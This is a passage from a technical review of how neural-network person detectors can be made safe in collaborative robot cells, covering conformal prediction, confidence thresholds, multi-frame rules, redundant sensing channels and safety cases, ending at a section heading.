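A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares each image with the training data instead of checking individual boxes. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) uses such monitors in a system that predicts how a person beside a robot arm will move. The image monitor distinguished people from tigers almost perfectly, but that is an easy test. In the main experiment, the monitors removed only 2 of 436 wrong predictions, so most errors occurred on inputs that looked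 familiar. The monitors took 45 of the system's 66 ms of processing time.

Uncertainty wrappers estimate a network's error rate from conditions such as blur and darkness. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains that a decision tree sorts inputs into groups by quality, each with its own error rate taken from test data. A separate check tests whether the network is operating within its intended conditions.

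For example, a network might make 20 errors in 10,000 bright, sharp images (0.2%) and 30 errors in 200 dark ones (15%). If the engineers count a missed person as an error, the estimate also covers images in which the network reports nobody, which a confidence score cannot do. The wrapper still depends on the list including the right conditions.

The boundaries between groups are abrupt. If the tree separates light from dark at 100 lux, the estimated error rate jumps from 0.2% to 15% when the light falls from 101 to 99 lux. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth these jumps. All five worked but were slower and harder to interpret than a decision tree. Any such estimate is also hard to fit into a safety case, because traditional safety standards do not usually involve estimating failure probabilities during operation (*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven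 models in safety-critical perception*, 2022).

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on calibration data to set a margin with a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer wants a circle around a person's estimated position that contains the true position at least 90% of the time. The engineer records 99 situations not used in training and measures the position error in each. The 90th smallest error, say 0.31 m, becomes the radius.

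The next person's error is the hundredth. If all hundred situations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It lies outside the circle only if its rank is 91 or higher, which has a probability of 10%. For n calibration examples and a permitted error probability ε, the general rule is:

radius = k-th smallest calibration error, with k = (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up

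probability that the true position lies inside ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

The argument requires no assumptions about the network, and a poor network results in a large radius. But k cannot be greater than n, so the engineer needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples. This is 9 examples for 90% coverage, 9,999 for 99.99%, and about four million for the error probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ that sensor performance class D permits. Conformal prediction therefore still requires many examples when errors must be very rare.

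The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets and all new images, and a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*). For example, the average is 99% if 98% of the people approaching a robot are standing and always inside the circle, while the other 2% are crouching and have a 50% chance of being outside it.

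If the share of crouching people rises to 20%, the average falls to 90%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports this kind of failure when the mix of classes or the images change. Calibrating each group separately helps, and *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this for object classes. Calibrating by posture would require enough recordings of crouching people and a way to recognise crouching.

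Andéol and colleagues applied the method to the confidence threshold of DETR. They calibrated it on 2,500 everyday photographs so that the detector would return fewer boxes than there were objects in at most 2% of images. On another 2,500 photographs, this happened in 1.9%. To achieve this, the detector had to return about 26 boxes per image on average. The guarantee concerns only the number of boxes, so an image of two people would count as a success if the detector missed both and returned two false alarms.

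### Conformal prediction beside a robot

Thumm and colleagues' system is the closest to one for a robot cell. It locates 13 joints of a person with YOLO26 and two cameras, predicts where the joints will be over the next 0.4 s, and surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere. They calibrated the spheres to contain the joint 99.99% of the time. A controller lets the robot move only if it can stop before reaching any space the person might occupy.

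On the test data, joints were outside their spheres in 0.016% of cases, above the intended 0.01%. This may be because Thumm and colleagues calibrated on half of one person's recordings and tested on another person, and people move differently. The typical volume of the spheres was 7.6 times smaller than under the assumption that body parts can move at 2.0 m/s in any direction.

To estimate the rate of dangerous failures, they placed the wrong predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to a contact that the controller had judged safe. From these results they calculated a PFH of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999% confidence, just within the limit for PL d. When they assumed normally distributed errors and left out the conformal calibration, the figure was 1.6 × 10⁻², or about one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

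The result depends heavily on how the simulated person used the space. At least one joint could be outside its sphere in up to 1.3% of predictions. With 900,000 checks an hour, that allows thousands of wrong predictions an hour, nearly all of them harmless because the person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the dangerous failure rate rises in proportion to that time, 30 minutes an hour would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of PL a.

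Thumm and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, partly because the system has only one channel. They also assume that exactly one person is present throughout, and leave entries and exits to future work. The spheres therefore bound the position error for a person the system has already found, but not the probability of missing someone who walks in.

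## How does a confidence score lead to a safe stop?

A detector's score affects the robot only after software has compared it with a threshold, worked out where the person is and passed a decision to the safety controller. Any of these steps can lose a correct detection.

### From one camera frame to the brakes

The table describes a worker walking towards the robot in the example cell. The robot moves at 1.0 m/s, and the required separation is 2.21 m, excluding the reaching allowance C.

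| Step | What happens | How the worker can go unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The network returns a box labelled "person" with a score of 0.62 | It returns no box |
| Threshold | The software keeps the box because 0.62 exceeds the threshold of 0.50 | At a threshold of 0.80, it deletes the box |
| Position | It converts the nearest depth reading inside the box into a position on the floor plan | The reading comes from the wall behind the worker |
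| Distance | It computes a gap of 2.15 m between worker and arm | It measures to the robot's base instead of the gripper |
| Decision | It reports a person inside the zone, because 2.15 m is less than 2.21 m | A filter holds the report back until more frames confirm it |
| Safety controller | The controller commands a category 2 stop | The report arrives late, and the controller relies on an old "zone empty" message |
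| Drives | The robot brakes for 0.40 s and holds its position | Worn brakes take longer |

In the worst case, the worker crosses the 2.21 m line just after the camera has taken a picture, and braking starts 0.37 s later. By the time the robot stops, the gap has shrunk by 1.80 m. The remaining 0.41 m allows for errors in the measured positions.

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a complete chain of this kind, built by researchers in Bogotá and Luxembourg. A depth camera mounted 3.45 m above the floor points down at a UR3, a small robot arm. A network finds people's heads in the image, and a tracker predicts a person's position when the network misses them. The robot runs at full speed while the nearest person is more than 1.55 m from its base, at half speed between 1.55 m and 0.80 m, and stops inside 0.80 m. It resumes by itself when the person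 has left.

In a labelled video of 900 frames, the system recognised 91.5% of the cases in which somebody was in the stop zone. In the outermost zone it recognised only 57.4%, mostly because it did not detect the person at all. The depth camera provides no data at the edges of its image, where people enter.

The stop zone is also too small. The researchers calculated 0.80 m using a response time of 28 ms, which excludes the camera and the network, and they dropped the allowances for position errors as negligible. They measured the distance from the robot's base, but the arm and gripper reach 0.66 m, so at full stretch only 0.14 m remains. A walking person covers that in 86 ms. The robot took 76 ms on average to stop with two people in view, so the researchers concluded that it stops in time. But that measurement starts when the vision software sends its message. At 30 images a second, waiting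 for the next image can add up to 33 ms, which brings the total to as much as 109 ms before the network has processed anything. The arm never stretched that far in the task they ran, so the tests did not expose the problem.

### Choosing the threshold

With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more people but also causes more needless stops. The table shows a hypothetical detector in a cell with 30 approaches an hour over an eight-hour shift, where each needless stop wastes 10 s.

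| Threshold | People missed per 1,000 approaches | People missed per shift | Needless stops per shift | Production time lost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 22 | 1 | 10 s |
| 0.50 | 30 | 7 | 6 | 1 min |
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 | 30 | 5 min |
| 0.05 | 6 | 1.4 | 180 | 30 min |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 protects about 14 more people per shift and loses less than a minute of production. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 protects one or two more and loses 25 minutes. The network still misses six people in 1,000 because it produces no box for them at any score, so no threshold can detect them. Even the lowest setting is far from meeting PL d, which at this traffic allows one miss in 30 million approaches.

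A simple calculation shows how low a sensible threshold is. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit, a missed person costs M units, and a detection has a probability p of being a person. Ignoring the detection costs p × M on average, and stopping costs 1 − p. Stopping is therefore the better choice whenever

p > 1 / (1 + M)

If a missed person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop for anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being a person. A threshold of 0.80 is best only if a needless stop is four times as bad as a missed person. Both results assume that the scores are calibrated and that the cell has no other protection. If a scanner also guards the cell, a miss by the network is less likely to cause harm.

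An engineer can also derive the threshold from test data. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, did this for 44 detectors, made by training each of four network designs 11 times. They selected the 348 pedestrians in their test images who were clearly visible and closer than about 22 m, the distance a car needs to brake from 30 km/h. For each detector, they looked for the highest threshold that kept the number of these pedestrians it missed to a minimum. A lower threshold would miss just as many of them and produce more false alarms.

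At the safe setting, even the detector with the fewest "ghosts", meaning boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, produced 0.48 per image. In a robot cell with 30 images a second, that would be about 14 ghosts a second, and the robot would never move. A fixed camera in a familiar hall should do much better than a camera on a vehicle driving through cities, but an integrator has to measure this.

The right threshold also differed widely between training runs of the same design, so whoever retrains a network has to set its threshold again, even if nothing else has changed. Seven of the 44 detectors missed one of the 348 people even at a threshold of 0.01. The other 37 found everyone, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 0.9%.

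### The York CSI:Cobot guidance

*Monitoring RAS operation*, practical guidance published by the University of York for cells with collaborative robots, includes a threshold of 80%. (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems.) Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote the guidance for CSI:Cobot, a demonstration project. A camera above the robot looks down on the cell. Mask R-CNN, a network that draws a box around each object and marks its outline, finds the operator and the robot. Software then checks whether their boxes overlap.

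The training images do not fit the camera position well. The researchers labelled up to 1,000 real images of the robot and produced many more with a simulator. For the operator, they took up to 2,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Few of the photographs in COCO show people from straight above. The guidance includes example images with high confidence scores but does not give a miss rate for the operator.

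The software discards any result with a score below 80%. Without a box for the operator, it finds no overlap and classifies the situation as safe. If the network finds a worker but scores the detection at 79%, the robot therefore behaves as if the cell were empty.

Position errors receive more care. Wang and colleagues repeated the camera calibration, which relates pixels to places in the cell, five times and found a spread of 5 cm. They enlarge each box by 5, 10 or 15 cm and describe the results as 68%, 95% and 99.7% confidence, the shares of a normal distribution that lie within one, two and three standard deviations. With only five calibrations, however, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, and three of them cover about 95% of further calibrations. The enlargement also covers only one source of error:

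- The network may draw the box in the wrong place. In Bricher and Müller's tests, whole-body recognition had a depth error of 0.40 m.
- The conversion from pixels to positions treats everything as if it lay in the plane of the robot's base. If the camera is 3 m above that plane, a hand 0.5 m above it and 1.0 m to the side of the camera appears to be 1.2 m away. This error of 0.2 m is larger than the largest enlargement, and it makes the hand seem farther from a robot below the camera than it is.
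- A discarded operator has no box to enlarge.

The next step depends on whether the situation is "safe" (an overlap of up to 0), "potential" (up to 10 pixels) or "dangerous" (more than 10 pixels). Wang and colleagues call these limits rather conservative, but the boxes begin to overlap only when the objects are about to touch, at least in the direction in which the arm points. The example cell needs a separation of 2.21 m at that moment. Enlarging both boxes by 15 cm triggers the warning earlier, at a gap of 0.30 m, but the worker and the robot close that gap in 0.12 s, and the example cell needs 0.37 s just to start braking.

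The "potential" level gives almost no extra warning. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and shows 4 m of floor, 10 pixels span about 2 cm. A walking person covers that in 13 ms, less than the time between two images.

The guidance addresses some of these objections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the network may miss an object in one image, but note that the camera supplies a continuous stream, so the network can detect the object in the next image. This helps when a worker's score fluctuates around the threshold, but not when a worker in an unusual suit scores 0.6 in every image, because the software discards every detection.

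They also write that the approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be "the sole safety system for a collaborative robot". If the robot's own force limits already make contact harmless, an overlap alarm is a reasonable extra. An integrator could also change the alarm's parameters, replacing the overlap test with a minimum distance of 2.21 m and lowering the confidence threshold. The system would still treat no detection as no danger, as many other systems do.

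### Safer rules for uncertain detections

The most important change is to let the robot move only while it receives current evidence that the zone is empty. The usual default is to keep moving when there is no position estimate for a person. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* simulates this default by combining real street video with simulated robots that should stop when a pedestrian comes within 0.5 m. In one scene, the system failed to stop in 56.7% of the dangerous moments. It had no estimate in 33.0 percentage points of these and a wrong estimate in the other 23.7. The missing detections slightly reduced the rate of needless stops, because a pedestrian whom the network misses cannot cause one. This means that a low rate of false alarms is not evidence of a good detector.

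Pippera Badguna and colleagues use the same default in a robot cell. Their software ignores scores below 0.65 and returns the robot to normal speed after 3 s without a detection. If a worker bent over the fixture and their score stayed below 0.65 for 3 s, the robot would return to normal speed with the worker still there.

An empty list of detections cannot show that a zone is empty, but a depth camera can supply some evidence. If every point of the floor in the zone returns the distance it had when the cell was empty, nobody is standing there. This check counts places the camera cannot see, such as the floor behind a pallet, as occupied. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* tests a similar rule on mobile robots, which may move only inside a corridor that the software has positively identified as passable. At the top of a staircase, where there was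 no obstacle to detect, the corridor rule rejected all 361 decisions to drive forward, while a check for obstacles alone would have approved them.

Objects with a low score or no clear class should count as people until there is evidence otherwise. In the same experiments, 89 detections had no usable score. The software kept them and gave them the largest safety margin, since discarding them would have removed real obstacles from the map. Shrinking the margin as the score rises would have been a mistake because people would have had a smaller margin than cabinets. People had an average score of 0.87 at a distance of 0.91 m, and cabinets at about the same distance had 0.61.

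Slowing down in a middle band makes this caution affordable. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the speed falls in a straight line across the warning field. If d is the current distance, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field, the robot runs at this fraction of its normal speed:

s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

The same ramp works in a cell that recalculates the required distance continuously. At a speed of v, in metres per second, the example cell needs a distance of 1.00 + 1.01v + 0.20v² metres. If the ramp rises from zero speed at 1.00 m to full speed (1 m/s) at 2.21 m, the robot moves at v when the person is 1.00 + 1.21v metres away. This exceeds the required distance by 0.20v(1 − v) metres, which is never negative between standstill and full speed, so the ramp always leaves enough room. A false alarm at 1.9 m then reduces the speed to 74% instead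 of stopping the robot. A lower threshold therefore disrupts the robot's work less, because many of the extra false alarms slow it only slightly.

Lost or implausible input should also stop the robot. The mobile robots hold their position if the camera image and the robot's own position data have different time stamps, or if the output of the image model has the wrong format. Each approved command expires after a set time, so an old approval cannot keep a robot moving. For a detector in a robot cell, useful checks include a minimum image brightness and a frame counter to detect frozen images.

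People leave a zone by crossing its edge, so a person's disappearance from the middle of the zone is also implausible input. The software in the street simulations keeps tracking a pedestrian through at most two missed detections, or 0.8 s, and then drops them. A robot cell should instead assume that the person is still there until the system has detected them leaving.

When a person's position is uncertain, the software can widen the required distance. In the street scene, the system subtracted two standard deviations of its position error from each measured distance before comparing it with the limit. This cut the missed dangers from 56.7% to 37.9%, but increased the time the simulated robots stood still needlessly from 1.1% to 11.7%. Of the remaining 37.9%, 33.0 points came from people without a position estimate, whom the wider margin could not help. Widening also requires a fairly good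 position estimate. With a cruder method, whose error was 1.72 m instead of 0.59 m, the same rule missed 51.5% of the dangers and only 7% of its stops were justified.

### What combining frames costs

Software can combine several frames to avoid missing people or to suppress false alarms, and the two aims require opposite rules. Suppose that in each frame a detector has a 10% chance of missing a person who is present and a 1% chance of reporting one who is not. For three independent frames, the results are:

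| Rule | Person missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any of the three frames shows a person | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Stop if at least two frames show a person | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Stop only if all three frames show a person | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring a detection to be confirmed over several frames, a common way to reduce false stops, here raises the miss rate by a factor of up to 270 and delays every correct stop by the frames needed for confirmation.

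Stopping on any detection also requires a longer separation distance. Most people will trigger the stop in the first frame, but if the safety case relies on nine frames, as in the Fraunhofer calculation, the distance must be long enough for people detected only in the ninth. At 30 frames a second, the eight extra frames take up to 0.27 s. The worker and the robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so the required distance in the example cell grows by 0.7 m, from 2.21 m to 2.90 m. Thirteen frames would require 3.25 m. The lower miss rate still depends on the misses being independent.

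Using extra frames only to delay a restart does not increase the required separation distance. A cell can stop on a single detection and resume only after 60 consecutive frames without one. This adds two seconds of waiting after each stop but requires no extra floor space.

### Fault signals and confidence information

The IEC 62998 documents distinguish two kinds of message that a safety-related sensor sends besides its result. One starts the fault reaction, the function that brings the machine to a safe state when something is broken. The other, confidence information, accompanies a result that is still usable.

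According to an annex in IEC's 2026 draft of the general standard, a systematic fault leads to the fault reaction, whereas an error leads to appropriate confidence information. A fault is an internal state that prevents the sensor from doing its job, such as a dead camera channel. An error is a difference between the sensor's output and the true value, such as a distance reading that is 0.2 m off because of dust in the air.

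When the safety controller receives a fault signal, it stops the robot. To act on confidence information, it needs a rule written in advance. The example cell requires a separation of 1.81 m, before any allowance for error in the person's measured position. Suppose the sensor reports a person at 2.60 m, accurate to within 0.40 m. The person could be as close as 2.20 m, so the robot continues. Then low sun shines through the loading door, and the sensor reports the same distance but accurate only to within 0.90 m. The person could now be as close as 1.70 m, so the robot has to slow down.

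The draft also gives an example of a sensor that outputs a decision with confidence information, such as "zone empty" and the probability that this is correct. The companion document on algorithms (IEC, 2023) covers how an integrator derives such a decision from measurements. A controller could then permit full speed only while the probability is high enough for PL d, and otherwise permit a slow movement that needs a lower performance level.

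A network's confidence score cannot simply replace confidence information. Class D permits a wrong decision with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 leaves a 1% chance of error, which is 40,000 times as high. The score also applies only to a detected box, while the dangerous decision is to treat space without a box as free of people.

The fault signal does not cover the network's worst errors either. The draft's definition of a fault includes deficiencies from an earlier stage such as design, which covers a network that never learned to recognise crouching people. But the sensor sends no signal in this case because it does not detect the fault. Developers have to find such faults before the sensor goes into service, so the draft includes an analysis during design to prevent them.

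### Restarting, and stops that nobody needed

If the detector loses a worker beside the arm, an automatic restart endangers that worker. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar accident with a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi's software misjudged the situation, and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging a pedestrian along the street.

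The safest solution is a stop that lasts until somebody confirms from outside the zone that it is clear. With 30 approaches an hour and 10 s for each confirmation, the cell loses 8% of its time. With an automatic restart after 3 s without a detection, it loses 2.5%. A combined system restarts the robot automatically if it has tracked the person out of the zone, and waits for a confirmation if the person disappeared inside it. The delay then depends on how often the tracker loses people, which gives the operator of the cell a reason to improve the tracker.

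Needless stops also tempt people to tamper with the safeguard, as Pilz notes in a white paper on fault tolerance. At a threshold of 0.05, the invented detector stops the robot needlessly every 2.7 minutes. A crew under pressure to meet its target may well tape over the camera's input or ask an engineer to raise the threshold, either of which makes the cell less safe without any visible sign.

Raising the threshold may also be the wrong remedy, because the detector does not cause all false alarms. In the street simulations, one stopping rule used only the sideways distance in the image and ignored depth. With perfectly accurate positions it never missed a danger, but robots stood still 22% to 52% of the time with nobody near. Measuring depth better removes these needless stops, whereas a higher threshold only makes the detector miss people. On the mobile robots with the corridor rule, the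 software also withheld motion in 43.6% of its decisions in an office with no moving obstacles, which is too often for any production line.

An integrator who wants fewer stops should therefore log each one with its image and look for the cause. The integrator can then, for example, move a jacket that hangs on a hook or cover a reflective surface. Brief interruptions in the data also often cause stops. According to Pilz, safety engineering has so far followed the principle of shutting down as fast as possible after any fault. A cell can instead tolerate a short gap if the separation distance allows for it. Tolerating 0.1 s without images would add 0.26 m to the distance in the example cell.

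### Machines for which stopping is not safe

All the rules so far treat a needless stop as only a loss of time. This is true for an arm bolted to the floor, with a few exceptions. Cutting the power to a magnetic gripper drops the part it is holding, and an arm that holds its position after a stop can keep a trapped hand clamped.

Stopping a two-legged robot can cause an accident. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined this at Siemens with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried cubes between two stations. The robot falls if its power is cut while it walks, so it must stay powered after a stop and rely on the manufacturer's software to keep its balance. If the stop command arrives mid-step, the robot must first put its foot down.

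Ding and colleagues used a light curtain and a certified safety controller to detect people, and sent the stop command to the robot by radio. They measured 0.3 to 1.0 s for the robot to come to a standstill, and estimated at most 1.1 s for the whole chain, including 39 ms for the radio link. The link's monitoring timer allows up to 192 ms before it declares the connection lost, which would raise the total to about 1.3 s. A person walks 2 m in that time, and the robot may be walking towards them.

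Ding and colleagues also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. A performance level requires a known rate of dangerous failures, and nobody has established one for the balancing software, so they do not claim a performance level for the complete chain. They require a manual confirmation after every stop. The robot's own laser-based obstacle detection can also halt it, but they leave this function out of the safety calculation.

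For such a machine, a lower confidence threshold reduces injuries from missed detections, but the extra false alarms can cause injuries as well as lost time. Each false alarm forces the robot to break off a step, and it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The best threshold therefore depends on how often a stop ends in a fall, as well as on how often the detector misses somebody.

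## How can a cell stay safe when the detector is wrong?

If the network returns no box for a person, no confidence threshold can protect them. Their safety then depends on whether something else in the cell can stop the robot without interference from the network. A designer can combine a network with other sensors in four basic ways, and each requires different evidence about the network. The figures below assume 30 approaches an hour and a target of PL d, and do not account for hardware faults.

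| Arrangement | What happens when the network is wrong about a person | What tests must show about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | The robot keeps moving | It fails to report a person in fewer than one approach in 30 million |
| A scanner always stops the robot, and the network only slows it earlier | The robot stops when the person reaches the scanner's protective field | Nothing about detection, but it must be unable to raise the speed limit or disable the scanner |
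| A scanner stops the robot unless the network reports a vehicle | The robot stops if the network reports nothing and keeps moving if it reports a vehicle | It labels a person as a vehicle in fewer than one approach in 30 million |
| Two different channels, either of which can stop the robot | The other channel stops the robot, unless it misses the person too | It misses a person in fewer than one approach in about 5,500, if the channels' misses are independent |

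Confirming the figure for a network alone would take about 90 million approaches without a miss, so designers look for other equipment that can meet part of the safety requirement. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) allows lower requirements on the learned component where components without machine learning provide redundancy.

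### A scanner that the network cannot overrule

A cell relies least on the network when a certified scanner has full control of the stop and the network can only slow the robot before anyone reaches the protective field. If the network misses somebody, the robot brakes hard when that person reaches the edge of the field, instead of slowing gently beforehand. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes this case, in which a conventional safety function guards AI-controlled equipment, from the use of AI inside the safety function.

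An integrator can easily make the network part of the safety function without deciding to. Suppose the scanner reacts in 0.1 s and locates a person to within 0.1 m. Leaving out the reaching allowance C, the robot from the example cell then needs 1.21 m at 1.0 m/s but only 0.47 m at 0.25 m/s. An integrator who trusts the network to slow the robot in time may shrink the scanner's field to 0.47 m to save floor space. If the network then misses someone, the robot is still moving at 1.0 m/s when the scanner reacts, and the field is 0.74 m too small.

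The integrator can save the space safely by letting the safety controller switch to the small field only while the robot's safety-rated speed monitoring confirms the lower speed. If the network misses a person, the large field is then still active when they approach. But the scanner still stops the robot for every passing vehicle, which is the problem that made neural networks attractive.

### Letting the network discount vehicles

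The next step is to let the network override the scanner when it identifies the object as a vehicle. If the scanner registers something and the network returns no box, the robot stops, so a person is in danger only if the network labels them as a vehicle. In the invented test of 1,000 people discussed earlier, the better detector missed one person and labelled another as a vehicle, and only the second error would be dangerous with this override.

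This halves the number of dangerous errors but does not change the limit. At 30 approaches an hour, one mislabelled person in 1,000 means a dangerous error every 33 hours, about 30,000 times as often as PL d allows. The scanner's certificate does not help, because the controller ignores the scanner during an override. The override therefore has to meet the full requirement of the safety function.

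The override can also expose people whom the network has labelled correctly or failed to detect. If it switches off the whole protective field, a worker walking behind the vehicle is unprotected. The override should therefore cover only the vehicle's outline and end as soon as the network's signal stops.

The override would be safer if the controller granted it only when the vehicle itself also reports, over a safety-rated link, that it is at that spot. If a vehicle is there for three minutes an hour and people come and go independently of it, the permitted rate of mislabelling rises twentyfold, to one approach in 1.5 million. But workers often walk over because a vehicle has arrived with parts, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

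### Two channels, either of which can stop the robot

With two channels, the robot endangers a person only when both miss them. If the misses are independent, the two miss rates multiply, so each channel may miss up to one person in about 5,500. Confirming that takes about 20,000 approaches without a miss, or some 670 hours of operation in one cell. The number of approaches is a little higher than the rule of three gives because the results for both channels have to hold at once.

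Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show how quickly the advantage disappears. If each channel has a miss rate of p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if both always miss the same people), then

probability that both miss ≈ ρ × p + p²

The second term is the probability that both channels would fail if their failures were independent. The first term is usually far larger, because p is tiny. With a correlation of only 0.01, adding a second channel reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of 100, however reliable each channel is.

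Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when each had its own. Using different network designs barely changed it. Training the networks to make different errors could remove the correlation, but made each network less accurate. These tasks are simple, so the results provide only limited evidence about person detection, but they suggest that two networks trained on the same images hardly count as two independent channels.

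Detectors that use different sensors do better, but their errors are still correlated. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-based detector with a laser-based one on 187,544 objects in the same street scenes. Within 10 m of the car, the camera-based detector missed 18.7% of objects and the laser-based one missed 15.6%. Both missed the same object in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Across all distances, 37.1% of pedestrians were missed by both detectors, compared with an expected 29.4%. Both detectors missed far too many objects for a safety function, and a correlation measured at such high miss rates may not hold at low ones.

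The next table applies these correlations to two channels that each miss one person in 5,500.

| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss the person | Dangerous misses at 30 approaches an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 approach in 30 million | one in 114 years of continuous operation |
| 0.01 | 1 in 540,000 | one in 2 years |
| 0.16 | 1 in 34,000 | one in 7 weeks |
| 0.6 | 1 in 9,100 | one in 13 days |

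Testing cannot easily rule out a small correlation between the two channels' failures. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which the second channel was supposed to make unnecessary. The case for two channels therefore has to rest largely on knowing why each one fails.

### When both channels fail for the same reason

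Darkness is a shared cause that can make two detectors miss the same person. Suppose two cameras on different walls each feed their own network. In normal light, each network misses one person in 10,000. The lights are off in one of every 1,000 approaches, and each network then misses half of the people. Averaged over all approaches, each network misses about 0.06% of people.

In the dark, both networks miss the same person in a quarter of approaches. Over all approaches, that is one joint miss in 4,000, or one dangerous miss every 133 hours at 30 approaches an hour. This is 700 times as often as the one in about 93,000 hours found by multiplying the two networks' average miss rates, even though the networks err independently of each other in the dark.

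Replacing one of the cameras with a laser scanner that also misses 0.06% of people, but at the same rate in any light, would bring the joint rate back down to one miss in 93,000 hours. Stopping the robot whenever a light sensor detects darkness would work even better, because both networks would then operate only in conditions where each misses one person in 10,000 and together they would miss one in 100 million.

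How a second sensor should differ from the first depends on why the first one fails. A scanner helps in the dark, but a tall pallet hides a worker from both a scanner and a camera mounted on the same side of the cell. In that case, a second camera on the opposite wall helps more than a second type of sensor. Two cameras with separate networks may both miss a worker in an unfamiliar protective suit, whereas a scanner does not need to recognise the suit.

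Some shared causes of failure are in the electronics and software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that frozen images and delays can corrupt sensor data before the system combines it, and that the combined effect of wear and outside disturbances can look like ordinary variation in the scene. Two channels that share a computer, a clock or a power supply can therefore fail together. A single network that takes data from every sensor is also only one channel, and Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that such a network must be tested directly.

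Letting either channel stop the robot also increases needless stops. If each channel causes 30 per shift, the cell may have up to 60.

### Motion detection as a second channel

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer added a second channel of this kind by running a conventional motion-detection algorithm alongside their neural network. The algorithm uses no machine learning and can pick up movement where the network fails to recognise a person. It is a sensible complement because a worker in a fire protection suit still moves like any other worker.

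How reliable motion detection must be depends on how many people the network misses. The tested network missed a quarter of the people in deliberately hard test images. At that rate, motion detection could miss no more than one approach in 750,000 if the cell is to meet PL b at 30 approaches an hour. Motion detection would then provide almost all of the protection, because the network would reduce missed approaches only by a factor of four. Both channels also use the same three ceiling cameras, so darkness or a camera system failure affects both.

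Motion detection misses a person who stands still. Nobody can enter a cell without moving, so this matters mainly after the robot has stopped. The motion detector will miss a worker who bends over the fixture and holds still for a few seconds, and if the network also fails to detect them in that posture, the arm would start moving beside them on an automatic restart. Restarting only after the system has tracked the person out of the cell prevents this, as does comparing the depth image with one of the empty cell.

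The arm causes another gap, because software that ignores the arm's own movement may also ignore a hand beside the gripper.

The Fraunhofer cell should keep running when an automated vehicle passes, but a motion detector cannot tell a vehicle from a worker. If any movement stops the robot, every passing vehicle will stop it. If the software ignores movement inside boxes that the network has labelled as vehicles, motion detection can still protect workers the network misses, but not workers it mistakes for vehicles.

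### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assessor has to judge all these pieces together, and a safety case organizes them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument has a main claim, such as "the robot does not endanger people more often than PL d allows". This claim rests on narrower claims, the reasons why they together imply the main one, and the test reports, calculations and certificates that support each of them.

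AMLAS provides a template for the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. The engineers define which of the system's safety requirements the component has to fulfil, given the rest of the design.
2. They translate these into measurable requirements. For "identify pedestrians in their correct position", one could be that no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person.
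3. They specify and collect the data, keeping the images for final testing separate.
4. They train the network and record their choices.
5. They test it on images that had no influence on training.
6. They install it in the system, test the whole, and plan how the system will respond to the errors they expect.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument. The safety requirements it starts from are assumed to be correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to show that they are. For a robot cell, this includes showing that the distance calculation and the performance level are correct.

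### SMIRK, a published example

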